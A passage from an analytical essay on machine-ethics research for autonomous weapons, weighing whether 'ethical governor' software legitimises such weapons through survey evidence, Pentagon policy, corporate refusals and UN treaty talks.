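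How much they should doubt it depends partly on numbers. Suppose that ethical software cuts civilian deaths per operation by a fraction *r*, and that the extra acceptance leads governments to launch a fraction *g* more operations. Total civilian deaths are then (1 + *g*)(1 − *r*) times what they were before, so they fall only if *g* is less than *r*/(1 − *r*). If the software prevents a fifth of the deaths, a 25% rise in operations cancels the benefit. If it prevents half, operations would have to double. Nobody knows either figure for autonomous weapons, and the formula ignores what the operations achieve. It does show that a modest improvement in conduct is much easier to cancel out than a very large one.

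The offsetting effect may not exist. Studies have generally found that giving clean needles to people who inject drugs reduced infections without increasing drug use, although opponents had plausibly argued that it would condone drug use and lead to more of it. The comparison is imperfect, because the officials who ran the needle programmes wanted people to stop using drugs, while an army that buys ethical software for its robots presumably wants more robots.

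### Refusing to do useful work

Defenders of the research may say, correctly, that a bad use does not discredit a finding. If a recognition system mistakes 2% of civilians for combatants, that figure remains accurate when an arms dealer quotes it in a brochure.

But critics can accept this and still object to the project. Choosing to study something is an action, and people can have moral reasons against it that don't depend on whether the results are true. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to participate in executions, even though a competent doctor might well spare the prisoner pain. It says this is because medicine is a profession dedicated to preserving life. Many people would add that a doctor's presence makes an execution look like a medical procedure. A doctor can accept the research on anaesthetics and still follow this rule.

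The same example shows the risk of refusing. When drug companies stopped supplying American prisons with drugs for lethal injections, some states had to delay executions. Others tried new methods, and in 2024 Alabama killed a prisoner with nitrogen gas, which no state had used before. An engineer who refuses to work on a governor might help to delay a robot, or might make it more likely that the robot is built without one. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that the major powers were obviously never going to accept a ban, so anyone who cares about justice in war should work on rules for the weapons. That may be right about a complete ban, but public resistance can also delay a weapon or keep it out of cities, and an engineer could reasonably not want to weaken that resistance.

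Engineers are less clearly to blame when someone else decides to misuse their work. If an army ignored Arkin's warnings about where not to use his design, most of the fault would be the army's. But he could not claim to be surprised by every use, since his university had promoted the project as a step towards deployment.

### A narrower objection

The objection is most convincing when aimed at the claims people make for the research. An institution acts wrongly if it cites ethical software in reply to an objection the software does not address, or claims more for the software than anyone has shown. Researchers who expect this to happen have a duty to state clearly what their results leave open. If they have good reason to think the weapon is wrong even with the software, and that nobody will listen to their caveats, they should probably not take part.

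This version of the objection applies to DARPA's hope that its benchmark will help autonomy to win wider acceptance. A politician might take a high readiness level to mean that no moral objection to the weapon remained, and nothing in the number would show him that he was wrong. Someone who agrees with Sparrow that a robot cannot respect the people it kills would have the same objection to a weapon at level 9 as to one at level 1. This version does not condemn the laws of war, because a lawyer can say that a strike was lawful without implying that the war was just. It also does not depend on any resemblance between philosophy and software.

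The research can also make a weapon less acceptable. Diller and colleagues advised against deploying their simulated drone near bystanders, which gives the drone's opponents strong evidence. If the team had published only the drone's good recognition scores, the same experiment would have made it look ready for use.

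## What evidence shows about ethics claims and acceptance of autonomous weapons

The legitimation objection assumes that people or governments accept autonomous weapons more readily after hearing that the weapons behave ethically. An experiment could test this by describing the same weapon to everyone but telling only some people, chosen at random, that it checks every attack against the laws of war. The objection would gain support if those people approved of the weapon more than the rest did. For governments, the best evidence would be officials citing a contested weapon's ethical software to justify building or buying it. The objection would lose support if hearing about the checks made no difference to approval, or if armies adopted such weapons without anyone promising that they were ethical.

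Claiming that a weapon follows moral or legal rules is different from claiming that it keeps its own side's soldiers safe or that it mistakes fewer civilians for fighters. A robot that shot everyone in sight could keep its own side's soldiers safe, and a better camera might reduce mistaken identifications without any coded ethics. Researchers have mostly studied safety and accuracy.

### Opposition in opinion polls

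In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. Her *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* (openDemocracy) reports that 55% opposed them, nearly 40% strongly. The polling company Ipsos has since asked a similar question in many countries for Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban. Opposition was 56% in January 2017 and 61% in Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) reports that about 61% were opposed in a further poll of nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries. The lack of a fall in opposition over these years is little evidence against the objection that machine ethics legitimises automated killing, because few respondents are likely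 to have heard of machine ethics.

*Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports that 66% of opponents of autonomous weapons in the last Ipsos poll thought that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line. About 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about malfunctions. Reliable software could address the worry about malfunctions, but it should not satisfy someone who thinks no machine should decide to kill, however well it decides.

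### A survey that assumed robots would obey the law

Arkin's own survey is unusual because it asked respondents to assume that military robots would follow the same laws of war and code of conduct as soldiers. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin analyse 430 usable replies, mostly from people who found the survey through robotics conferences, magazines, mailing lists and similar channels. The table shows how many respondents accepted using a soldier or a robot in situations involving lethal force. Some respondents belong to more than one group.

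| Group | Replies | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roboticists | 234 | 65% | 54% | 31% |
| People with military experience | 127 | 79% | 70% | 44% |
| People with policymaking experience | 69 | 81% | 71% | 45% |
| General public | 116 | 64% | 49% | 25% |
| All respondents | 430 | 68% | 56% | 33% |

Only a third of respondents accepted an autonomous robot, even assuming it would obey the law. The assurance of lawful conduct evidently did not make the robot as acceptable as a soldier, but it might have raised acceptance from a lower level. The survey cannot show whether it did, because nobody answered the questions without the assurance. Two thirds of respondents also wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, so a promise that a robot would be merely as good as a soldier might not have impressed them.

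The figures are not reliable estimates of what these groups think. Moshkina and Arkin invited 268 state legislators and other politicians in Georgia and Oregon, and 13 replied, so most of the "policymakers" were people who said they had some experience of policymaking. Another 87 people began the survey but did not complete enough of it, and many stopped when the questions about using soldiers and robots began. Moshkina and Arkin suspect the subject made them uncomfortable. If so, the people who carried on were probably more tolerant of armed robots than those who left.

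Critics could also point out that Moshkina and Arkin describe the survey part of the project as an attempt to "understand, define, and shape expectations" about battlefield robots. That suggests they were interested in influencing opinion as well as measuring it, though "shaping" expectations can include lowering them, and they made no attempt to persuade anyone in the survey itself.

### Protecting soldiers

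Respondents to the same survey saw soldiers' safety as the clearest benefit of military robots. Some 79% considered it a significant benefit, compared with 53% for saving civilian lives, and 67% considered risk to civilians a significant concern. When Carpenter asked Americans to explain their views in their own words, most supporters of autonomous weapons also said they wanted to protect their own forces. According to Good Authority, a political science website, the public had almost no sense that such weapons might reduce war crimes against foreign civilians. Many supporters had apparently not heard this argument, which is Arkin's main case for the weapons.

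Horowitz (2016), in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, discusses his experiments on how much opposition to autonomous weapons depends on context. Among people who received no context, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and the rest were unsure. Support was significantly higher among people who read scenarios in which the weapons protected US troops or worked better than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the "public conscience". The Martens clause, a provision of the laws of war, invokes the public conscience as a standard for new weapons.

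In *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people only reasons to support the weapons and had not asked anyone to imagine robots going haywire or killing civilians. Horowitz replied that earlier surveys had already found opposition, so he wanted to see whether favourable information could weaken it. He suspected that unfavourable information would strengthen it.

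Carpenter has a good point if the aim is to find out what the public conscience demands. But the legitimation objection is about what happens when officials and manufacturers make one-sided claims, so an experiment that uses such claims comes closer to testing that objection. Horowitz's experiment is still limited as a test because it varied claims about the weapons' usefulness and the protection of troops, and left moral and humanitarian arguments for later researchers, as he suggested.

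Carpenter also cites research by the political scientist Sarah Kreps on American polls about drone strikes. Many of the questions were worded as if the strikes were legal and effective. Support fell when the questions left out these assumptions, and fell further when they included the possibility of civilian casualties. This is some of the closest available evidence that an assurance of legality can make a way of killing more acceptable. But the drones had human pilots, and because the questions combined legality with effectiveness, either assumption could have caused the difference.

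### Error rates and responsibility

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka came closer to testing Arkin's argument. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. In the story, a commander learns of a suspected training camp in a village and must choose between a drone whose pilot selects the target and one whose software selects it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, which differed in what they said about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents and about who would be held accountable.

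Rosendorf and colleagues report that only 7% of participants chose the autonomous drone when the story gave no information about the risk. They give their other results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing the autonomous drone between versions of the story. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds doubled. All other percentages below are approximate conversions of those ratios.

| What the story added | Chose the autonomous drone |
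|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | about 13% |
| Same risk, and officers will answer for unlawful deaths | about 16% |
| The autonomous drone carries a modestly lower risk | about 60% |
| The autonomous drone carries a much lower risk | about 65% |

The odds of people choosing the autonomous drone over the piloted one were about ten times higher when it was modestly more accurate than when the two carried equal risk. Increasing that advantage made no statistically reliable difference. Roughly a third of people still chose the piloted drone when it was much more likely to kill civilians by mistake, which suggests that some opposition has little to do with error rates.

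These percentages do not measure approval of autonomous weapons, because anyone who answered "neither" then had to pick one of the drones. A person who opposed the operation might have chosen the autonomous drone as the lesser evil. The choice is still relevant to Arkin's case, because he also compares a robot with a human alternative and assumes that someone will attack.

The promise that officers would be accountable had no reliable effect, which suggests that a responsibility advisor may not reassure the public. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose it. Sparrow's responsibility gap may be a serious moral problem without being one of the main reasons people dislike these weapons.

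A month later, the researchers also measured the original respondents' concern for human dignity, partly by asking about a machine that would carry out executions by itself. People who cared more about dignity were somewhat less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but this association disappeared among those who had read that the autonomous drone was more accurate. Many people seem willing to set aside an objection of principle if that would spare civilians, as Sparrow might be on Heller's reading.

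The experiment therefore supports one part of the legitimation objection, that many more people will prefer an autonomous weapon if they believe it makes fewer mistakes. But in the story the advantage came from "data from previous operations", with no mention of rules, ethics or a governor. The result alone doesn't show that ethical software misleads people, since preferring the drone that kills fewer civilians may be a sensible choice.

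### Newer surveys

Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann later tested the same idea in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of mistakes. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, so the earlier American results probably did not depend on the choice of Boko Haram as the enemy. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

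In *Morally opposed*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) used two American election surveys to separate people who object to autonomous weapons in themselves from people concerned about the results of using them. They found that moral conviction was common, but that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. This makes a humanitarian argument a more promising way to gain support than Carpenter's earlier findings might suggest. People may find the argument persuasive when they hear it, even if they rarely think of it themselves.

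In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, found that fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force.

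This raises the possibility that a good experience with a chatbot increases support for military AI more than research on ethical weapons does. The survey cannot establish this, because people who like technology may favour both chatbots and military AI for that reason. *Adopting AI* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that this effect would extend to weapons. In its American surveys from 2018 and 2020, people who knew more about AI were more supportive of every autonomous application they covered except weapons, and opposition to military uses grew slightly between the two years.

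### What governments and companies have claimed

The British Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note is the official text closest to the logic of the governor. In it, the ministry called firing without human authority "entirely legal" if software could apply the laws of war. The passage, which Bloomfield and Vurdubakis quote, lists military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, but names no research or product that could assess them. The ministry stated a condition for legality and did not claim there that anyone had met it.

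The US Air Force was more confident in its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft. It predicted that advances in AI would let systems "make combat decisions and act within legal and policy constraints" without necessarily needing human input, while people monitored how the systems carried out those decisions. Like Arkin, the Air Force expected software to keep a weapon within the law, but its prediction does not depend on his design.

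Officials in both countries had opportunities to hear Arkin's argument. Arkin's final report lists 26 talks, including one at the Royal United Services Institute in London in February 2008, three years before the British note. He also spoke to an Army Science Board study in April 2009 and at an Air Force symposium that August, though the symposium was probably too late to affect the Air Force's plan. These contacts make influence possible, but the shared vocabulary has a simpler explanation. Distinction and proportionality are legal duties, so a ministry that had never heard of Arkin would still have had to mention them when discussing a new weapon.

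Governments have also claimed humanitarian benefits for weapons with no ethical software. In 2013 President Obama defended strikes by remotely piloted drones as "the course of action least likely to result in the loss of innocent life". In 2018 the United States gave the UN talks in Geneva a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy in weapons. Its examples included munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians, and better estimates of an attack's effects. The United States also argued that automating target selection and engagement could make attacks more accurate. Like Arkin, it argued that technology can reduce civilian deaths, but none of its examples requires a robot to apply moral rules.

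Companies offer several kinds of reassurance. Anduril says that an operator makes the final decision on each Altius attack, which is almost the opposite of saying that the machine can be trusted with it. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon argued publicly over restrictions that Anthropic wanted on military uses of its systems. CoVar's claim to be working on "a new mathematics of ethics" is much closer to what critics of machine ethics fear, but CoVar was describing its work for DARPA's ASIMOV programme, so it already had a research contract when it made the claim.

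DARPA has said that quantitative standards would be critical to wider acceptance of autonomy. This is the clearest official link between measuring ethics and gaining acceptance, and it shows that a funder expected such an effect. The benchmark may not have that effect, especially if it accurately gives a weapon a low score.

### Weapons that advanced without a governor

Governments accepted autonomous weapons without waiting for ethical software, which suggests that they did not need it to accept them. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun to defend its ships since 1980, and the Harpy was seeking out radars in the early 1990s. Moshkina and Arkin wrote in 2007 that armed unmanned systems were already in place or on their way in Iraq, Afghanistan, the Israeli-Palestinian border and the Korean Demilitarized Zone, though people controlled many of these. Arkin did not finish his prototype of ethical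 software until 2009.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 report from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists air defence systems, vehicle protection systems, robotic sentries and loitering weapons that can engage targets autonomously. These weapons have clear military uses. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a drone that can find its own target is still useful after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Jungherr and colleagues note that autonomous drones and ground robots have given Ukraine a tactical advantage against Russia.

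The governor seems to have had little success with the institution that paid for it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he did not know whether the Department of Defense would ever use it. Officials kept talking to him, which he thought might mean they were interested in more research. He had not designed the prototype for use in the field. Targeting software is usually secret, so an army could have copied parts of the design without announcing it, but critics would need evidence of that before blaming the governor for a particular weapon.

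This history is strong evidence that machine ethics was not necessary for autonomous weapons in general, but weaker evidence about the weapons that worry critics most. A gun that shoots down missiles over the sea endangers few civilians, so a government hardly needs an ethical argument for it. A robot that searches a town for gunmen would face much more resistance, and a claim that it obeyed the laws of war might make a real difference to whether a parliament allowed it.

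### Cause and effect

The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could use the same story about Boko Haram, tell everyone that both drones carry the same risk to civilians, and tell half of them that the autonomous drone also checks each attack against the laws of war. If more people in that half chose the autonomous drone, the claim about rules would have raised support without any reduction in the stated risk to civilians. Researchers could also vary the name of the software, because *How to Engage the Public* (2015) warns that describing robots in human terms can bias the answers. The terms "ethical governor" and "guilt" may have some of that effect.

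Researchers should run another version that gives no figures for the risk, since members of the public seldom see any. Rosendorf and colleagues asked 300 Americans to estimate the risks, and on average they guessed a 55% chance that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target, compared with 37% for the piloted one. Someone who heard that the autonomous drone had an ethical governor might lower the first estimate and so accept the drone more readily. Lowering the estimate would be a mistake if the governor was the only difference, because it does not improve target recognition.

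Reassuring people about mistakes is probably the most plausible way for machine ethics to make autonomous weapons more acceptable than they deserve to be. People care a great deal about mistakes and generally expect machines to make more of them than humans do, and the word "ethical" could easily suggest that engineers have solved this problem. Each of these steps needs testing, because people might instead ignore the claim or become more suspicious of a weapon whose makers felt the need to call it ethical.

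It is harder to show that ethics claims make governments more accepting of autonomous weapons, because nobody can randomly assign ministries to hear about Arkin's ethical governor. Similar language in his papers and official plans is weak evidence of his influence, since both draw on the same laws. The influence may also run the other way, since the US military was already investing heavily in robots when Arkin began his project, and he cited that investment as a reason to work on their ethics. If interest in autonomous weapons leads to both the weapons and the research on making them ethical, the two will grow together even if the research changes nobody's mind.

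Records of a particular decision would be stronger evidence. Critics could look for a programme that officials had delayed on moral or legal grounds and then approved after a demonstration of ethical software, with minutes or testimony showing that the demonstration changed their minds. A minister's speech after the contract was signed would be much less useful, because it might only show how the government defended a decision it had already made. The speech could still affect what the public accepted, so machine ethics research might influence how long people tolerated the use of a weapon even if it had no influence on the decision to buy it.

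## Whether technical work can change the decision to automate force

Arkin's governor evaluates an attack only after somebody has authorised the robot to use lethal force. By then a government has paid for the robot, an army has accepted it and an officer has sent it on a mission. Even if the governor blocked every attack on that mission, the robot would still be an autonomous weapon on patrol the next day. Better software would not change this, because the check runs after the decision to automate. Technical work can affect that decision only if its results reach the people responsible before they make it.

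### Who decides

In 2026, a few US officials made a large part of the decision to automate force. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in June President Trump ordered national security agencies to speed up their development, purchase and use of AI for intelligence and warfighting. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes a new post, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created by memo, for managing unmanned offensive and defensive systems. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth proposed the command in October, and by December the Pentagon had set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan.

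The Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April, without telling the public. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, people currently initiate actions. It envisions a later stage in which AI initiates them while people monitor, and perhaps complete autonomy after that. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

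The doctrine acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply any. Machine ethics researchers might be able to supply them. This would remove an obstacle that the Pentagon itself has named, as with the British note of 2011.

Whether a technical finding matters to an official depends on the official's reasons. An official who would let a robot hunt gunmen in a town only if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers needs to know its error rate. Officials who think no machine should choose whom to kill can ignore the error rate, as can those who will buy the robot because a rival has.

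### The claim that autonomous weapons are coming anyway

Arkin assumes that armies will use autonomous robots whatever he does. The American doctrine makes a more cautious version of this claim. It warns that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The full argument has four steps:

1. Some state will build weapons that act faster than people can.
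2. A state without such weapons would lose to a state that had them.
3. So every state that can build them will do so.
4. So people who care about civilians should work on how the weapons behave, because they cannot prevent them.

The first step is already true of some weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles. The second is much more plausible for a warship under missile attack than for a checkpoint in an occupied town, where an army can let a guard take ten seconds to look at a driver. An argument from speed therefore supports some autonomous weapons but not others, and it is weakest for those that would operate among civilians.

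The third step treats each state's choice as if the others' choices were fixed. Suchman describes a circle in which armies automate to keep up with faster attacks, come to depend on complex, vulnerable networks, and then automate further to protect those networks. She compares this with the nuclear policy of launching on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. A state in such a circle may have little choice on its own, but the states could agree to slow down together. That might be very difficult, especially if they could not check each other's software, but the difficulty does not make further automation inevitable. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today, partly because governments worked hard to prevent more.

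Sharkey takes the word "evitability", meaning avoidability, from the title of an Asimov story. He thinks the main obstacle to a ban is a mistaken idea of what robots can do, which journalists, soldiers and some roboticists encourage by describing robots in human terms. A Pentagon official praised robots because they do not get hungry, feel afraid or forget their orders. Sharkey points out that this is also true of a landmine and his washing machine. In the 1990s, a colonel stopped a test of a robot that cleared mines by stamping on them, because he found it inhumane to watch the robot lose its legs one by one.

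Sharkey also compares an ethical robot to a thermostat. Suppose the owner of a care home saves money by turning down the heating until the residents fall ill, and a court makes him install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. People made the moral decision when they had the thermostat installed, so nobody would call the device itself ethical. Sharkey quotes a Pentagon advisory board that took a similar view of Arkin's work. The board concluded that treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality distracts from writing suitable rules of engagement and making sure people use the systems ethically.

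Clearer language might make officials less credulous, but it would not remove the military reasons for autonomy. An army that fully understood a robot's limits might still want one that could find enemy radars after losing its radio link. Suchman and Weber's account of automation covers this case better, because the practices they want changed include budgets, doctrines and contracts as well as misleading language. The 2026 memos fit their account. A later secretary could withdraw them, but reversing the policy would become harder once the army had bought the drones and trained its units to depend on them.

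To use this argument, Arkin also needs to explain why an army that no moral objection can stop would accept a moral restraint. Perhaps it would, because a governor would restrict the army much less than giving up the weapon would. But this suggests that the army would accept the governor only while the restriction was minor, and would loosen it when it blocked attacks that commanders badly wanted.

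### Tests before fielding

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the closest thing to a test that an American autonomous weapon must pass. The 2023 version requires realistic testing and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some weapons from this review, such as crew-supervised guns that defend ships from missiles, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when a military need is urgent.

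These officials could reject a weapon because of a finding like that of Diller and colleagues, whose simulated drone marked targets beside civilians. They could also reject one for a low score on DARPA's benchmark, if the Pentagon made the benchmark part of the review. But they work for the department that wants the weapon. No refusal under the directive seems to have become public. There may never have been one, or developers may withdraw weak proposals before officials have to refuse them.

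The definition of an autonomous weapon affects who has to apply for senior review. Just Security argued in July 2026 that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people disagree about what the term means. An army could buy Altius drones as semi-autonomous weapons, without that review, and later change their settings in a way that makes it necessary. By then the army would already own the drones, and rejecting them would be more expensive.

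International law requires a more general check. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges a state that is developing or buying a new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Governments' own lawyers conduct these reviews, and few governments publish the results. The record on blinding lasers is not encouraging. In 1988, US Army lawyers concluded that it was lawful to use lasers against enemy soldiers, including lasers that could blind them. Blinding lasers were banned seven years later through the efforts of people other than those lawyers.

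Bad test results have ended programmes for weapons that were militarily ineffective. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that used radar and a computer to find and track targets, after trials showed it was little better than the Army's existing weapons. At a demonstration in 1982, the gun had swung towards the stand where the visiting officers were sitting.

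The Sergeant York would have left American soldiers exposed to enemy aircraft, so the Army had its own reason to take the test results seriously. If a robot's main fault is that it kills villagers it should have spared, most of the harm falls on people who have no say in the purchase. An army may still care about them, for moral reasons or because their deaths turn a population against it, but a test reliably protects them only if someone outside the programme can insist that the robot pass it.

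### Evidence that a requirement cannot be met

David Parnas, whose distinction between correct and reliable software Suchman uses, tried to stop a weapon on technical grounds. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield. He argued publicly that nobody should trust the shield's software because nobody could test it under realistic conditions. The remaining members concluded that the software was feasible if the designers chose a less centralised system.

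Parnas's argument was not enough to stop the initiative, which continued for another eight years. Suchman counts the problem he identified among the reasons it ended, but there were others, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. A government that dislikes one expert's finding that something is impossible can usually find another expert who thinks it is only difficult, and both may be sincere.

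Evidence of failure had more effect on the BLU-108, the heat-seeking submunition that Sharkey describes. It was part of a cluster bomb made by the American company Textron. US law allowed the export of cluster munitions only if no more than 1% of their submunitions failed to explode, and Textron said its bomb met this standard. When Saudi Arabia used the bomb in Yemen, Human Rights Watch investigators found unexploded warheads at several sites and questioned the claim. In May 2016 the Obama administration held up further deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and in August Textron announced it would stop making the bomb. The company mentioned that approval for foreign sales had become hard to get.

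The evidence about unexploded warheads carried weight because the law set a numerical standard to test the weapon against, and because the investigators did not work for Textron or the Pentagon. Congress and the White House also had the power to refuse a sale. Wide concern about civilian deaths in Yemen and a treaty against cluster munitions signed by more than 100 states contributed too. The bomb's ability to choose its own targets was not why it was stopped. But the case shows that technical evidence can help to end production of a weapon that already works well enough to sell.

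No law sets a comparable limit for mistaken identifications by an autonomous weapon. If a legislature banned such weapons from towns unless they misidentified fewer people than trained soldiers did, a study of a weapon's errors could keep it out of towns. The legislature would also have to decide whether to allow a weapon when the evidence is missing. Suchman thinks the burden of proof must fall on those who want the weapons, and general claims about progress in AI cannot meet it. Drug regulators place the same burden on companies, which cannot sell a drug merely because critics have failed to prove it dangerous.

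### Engineers and companies that refuse

Engineers can also withhold their work. In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Three years later many signed a pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Neither seems to have stopped any particular weapon, and a government that needs a few hundred programmers can ignore a pledge by several thousand if enough others are willing to do the work.

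A more specific threat had a quicker result. In 2018 more than 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a military AI laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The university's president promised that it would not develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control, and the researchers ended the boycott. They had leverage because the university wanted their visits and collaboration. But they may not have stopped anything, because the president said the university had never intended to build such weapons.

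A company can reverse its refusal to work on weapons, as Google did. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against its work on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge. Two of its executives said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. This resembles the argument from inevitability, and a company's management can act on it at any time because management holds the veto, not the employees who asked for the pledge.

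According to Anthropic, its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 involved autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the company would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose, but its spokesman denied that it wanted to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. Judging by these statements, the two sides disagreed less about whether to build such weapons now than about whether a supplier may forbid them.

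Anthropic's reason for refusing was technical. Amodei said that current models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He also said that such weapons might one day be critical for national defence, and he offered to help with research to make the models more reliable. A refusal on these grounds lets engineers' findings directly affect what the company sells. It also commits the company to reconsider if engineers find that the models have become more reliable, whereas the objections made by Sparrow and by Purves and colleagues would remain.

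After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said preserved human responsibility for the use of force. A company can therefore keep its own product out of a weapon, and may draw public attention to a question that officials would have settled in private, but it cannot stop the weapon from being built if a competitor will supply the technology.

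### Treaty rules

States can also bind each other by treaty, and they have stopped one weapon this way before armies widely used it. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Technical work contributed to the ban. From 1989 the Red Cross had brought together eye doctors, laser experts and lawyers to study what the weapons would do and how badly blindness would affect the victims. It also helped that the weapons were fairly easy to define and that few generals thought they would lose a war without them.

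The same convention is now the main forum for autonomous weapons, which have much higher military stakes. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 states in support (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A General Assembly resolution carries political weight but does not oblige any state to give up a weapon.

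Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed that the convention's review conference in November open formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* adds that Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

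The result was the two-year process to produce an instrument that may or may not be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that the mandate uses the verb "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

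Thöni expects the talks to clarify which weapons the laws of war prohibit and which they only regulate. Technical evidence could affect where states draw that line. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. To apply the first prohibition, states would need engineers to assess how predictable a weapon's behaviour is, and a weapon that failed in testing might be illegal. The second would make a robot that attacked people illegal even if testing showed that it recognised every combatant perfectly.

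States that want stronger rules could write a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The largest military powers never joined those treaties, and several European states bordering Russia decided in 2025 to leave the one on landmines. But what happened to Textron's bomb suggests that a treaty can make a weapon harder to sell even in a country that rejects the treaty. A treaty would probably have less of this effect on a drone that an army assembles from commercial parts and software, because no single company would depend on export approval.

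### Arkin's moratorium and Fleischman's refusal

If an engineer who dislikes autonomous weapons works on them anyway, she may find a fault that keeps one out of a city, but her work may also help an army present the weapon as responsible. She can avoid giving that help by refusing to take part, but she then loses most of her chance to find the fault.

Arkin favours taking part in the technical work but delaying deployment. In his 2014 essay he called an outright ban premature and supported a moratorium proposed in 2013 by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The moratorium would keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield until they met international standards. Arkin thinks a ban would lead to avoidable deaths if research shows that robots would protect civilians better than soldiers do. His support for a moratorium fits his view that nobody yet knows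 whether his programme will succeed, and it answers the charge that he wants to hurry robots into war.

One convincing demonstration could end a moratorium like this, but a failed one would not turn it into a ban, because engineers could always ask for more time to improve the technology. Under a ban, those who wanted an exception would have to persuade other states to change the rules. The choice between a moratorium and a ban therefore depends partly on whether it would be worse to field weapons that kill more civilians than expected or to forbid weapons that would have saved some. It also depends on whether anything besides performance matters, since someone who believes that a robot wrongs even the combatants it kills has no reason to accept a moratorium that ends when the robots become accurate.

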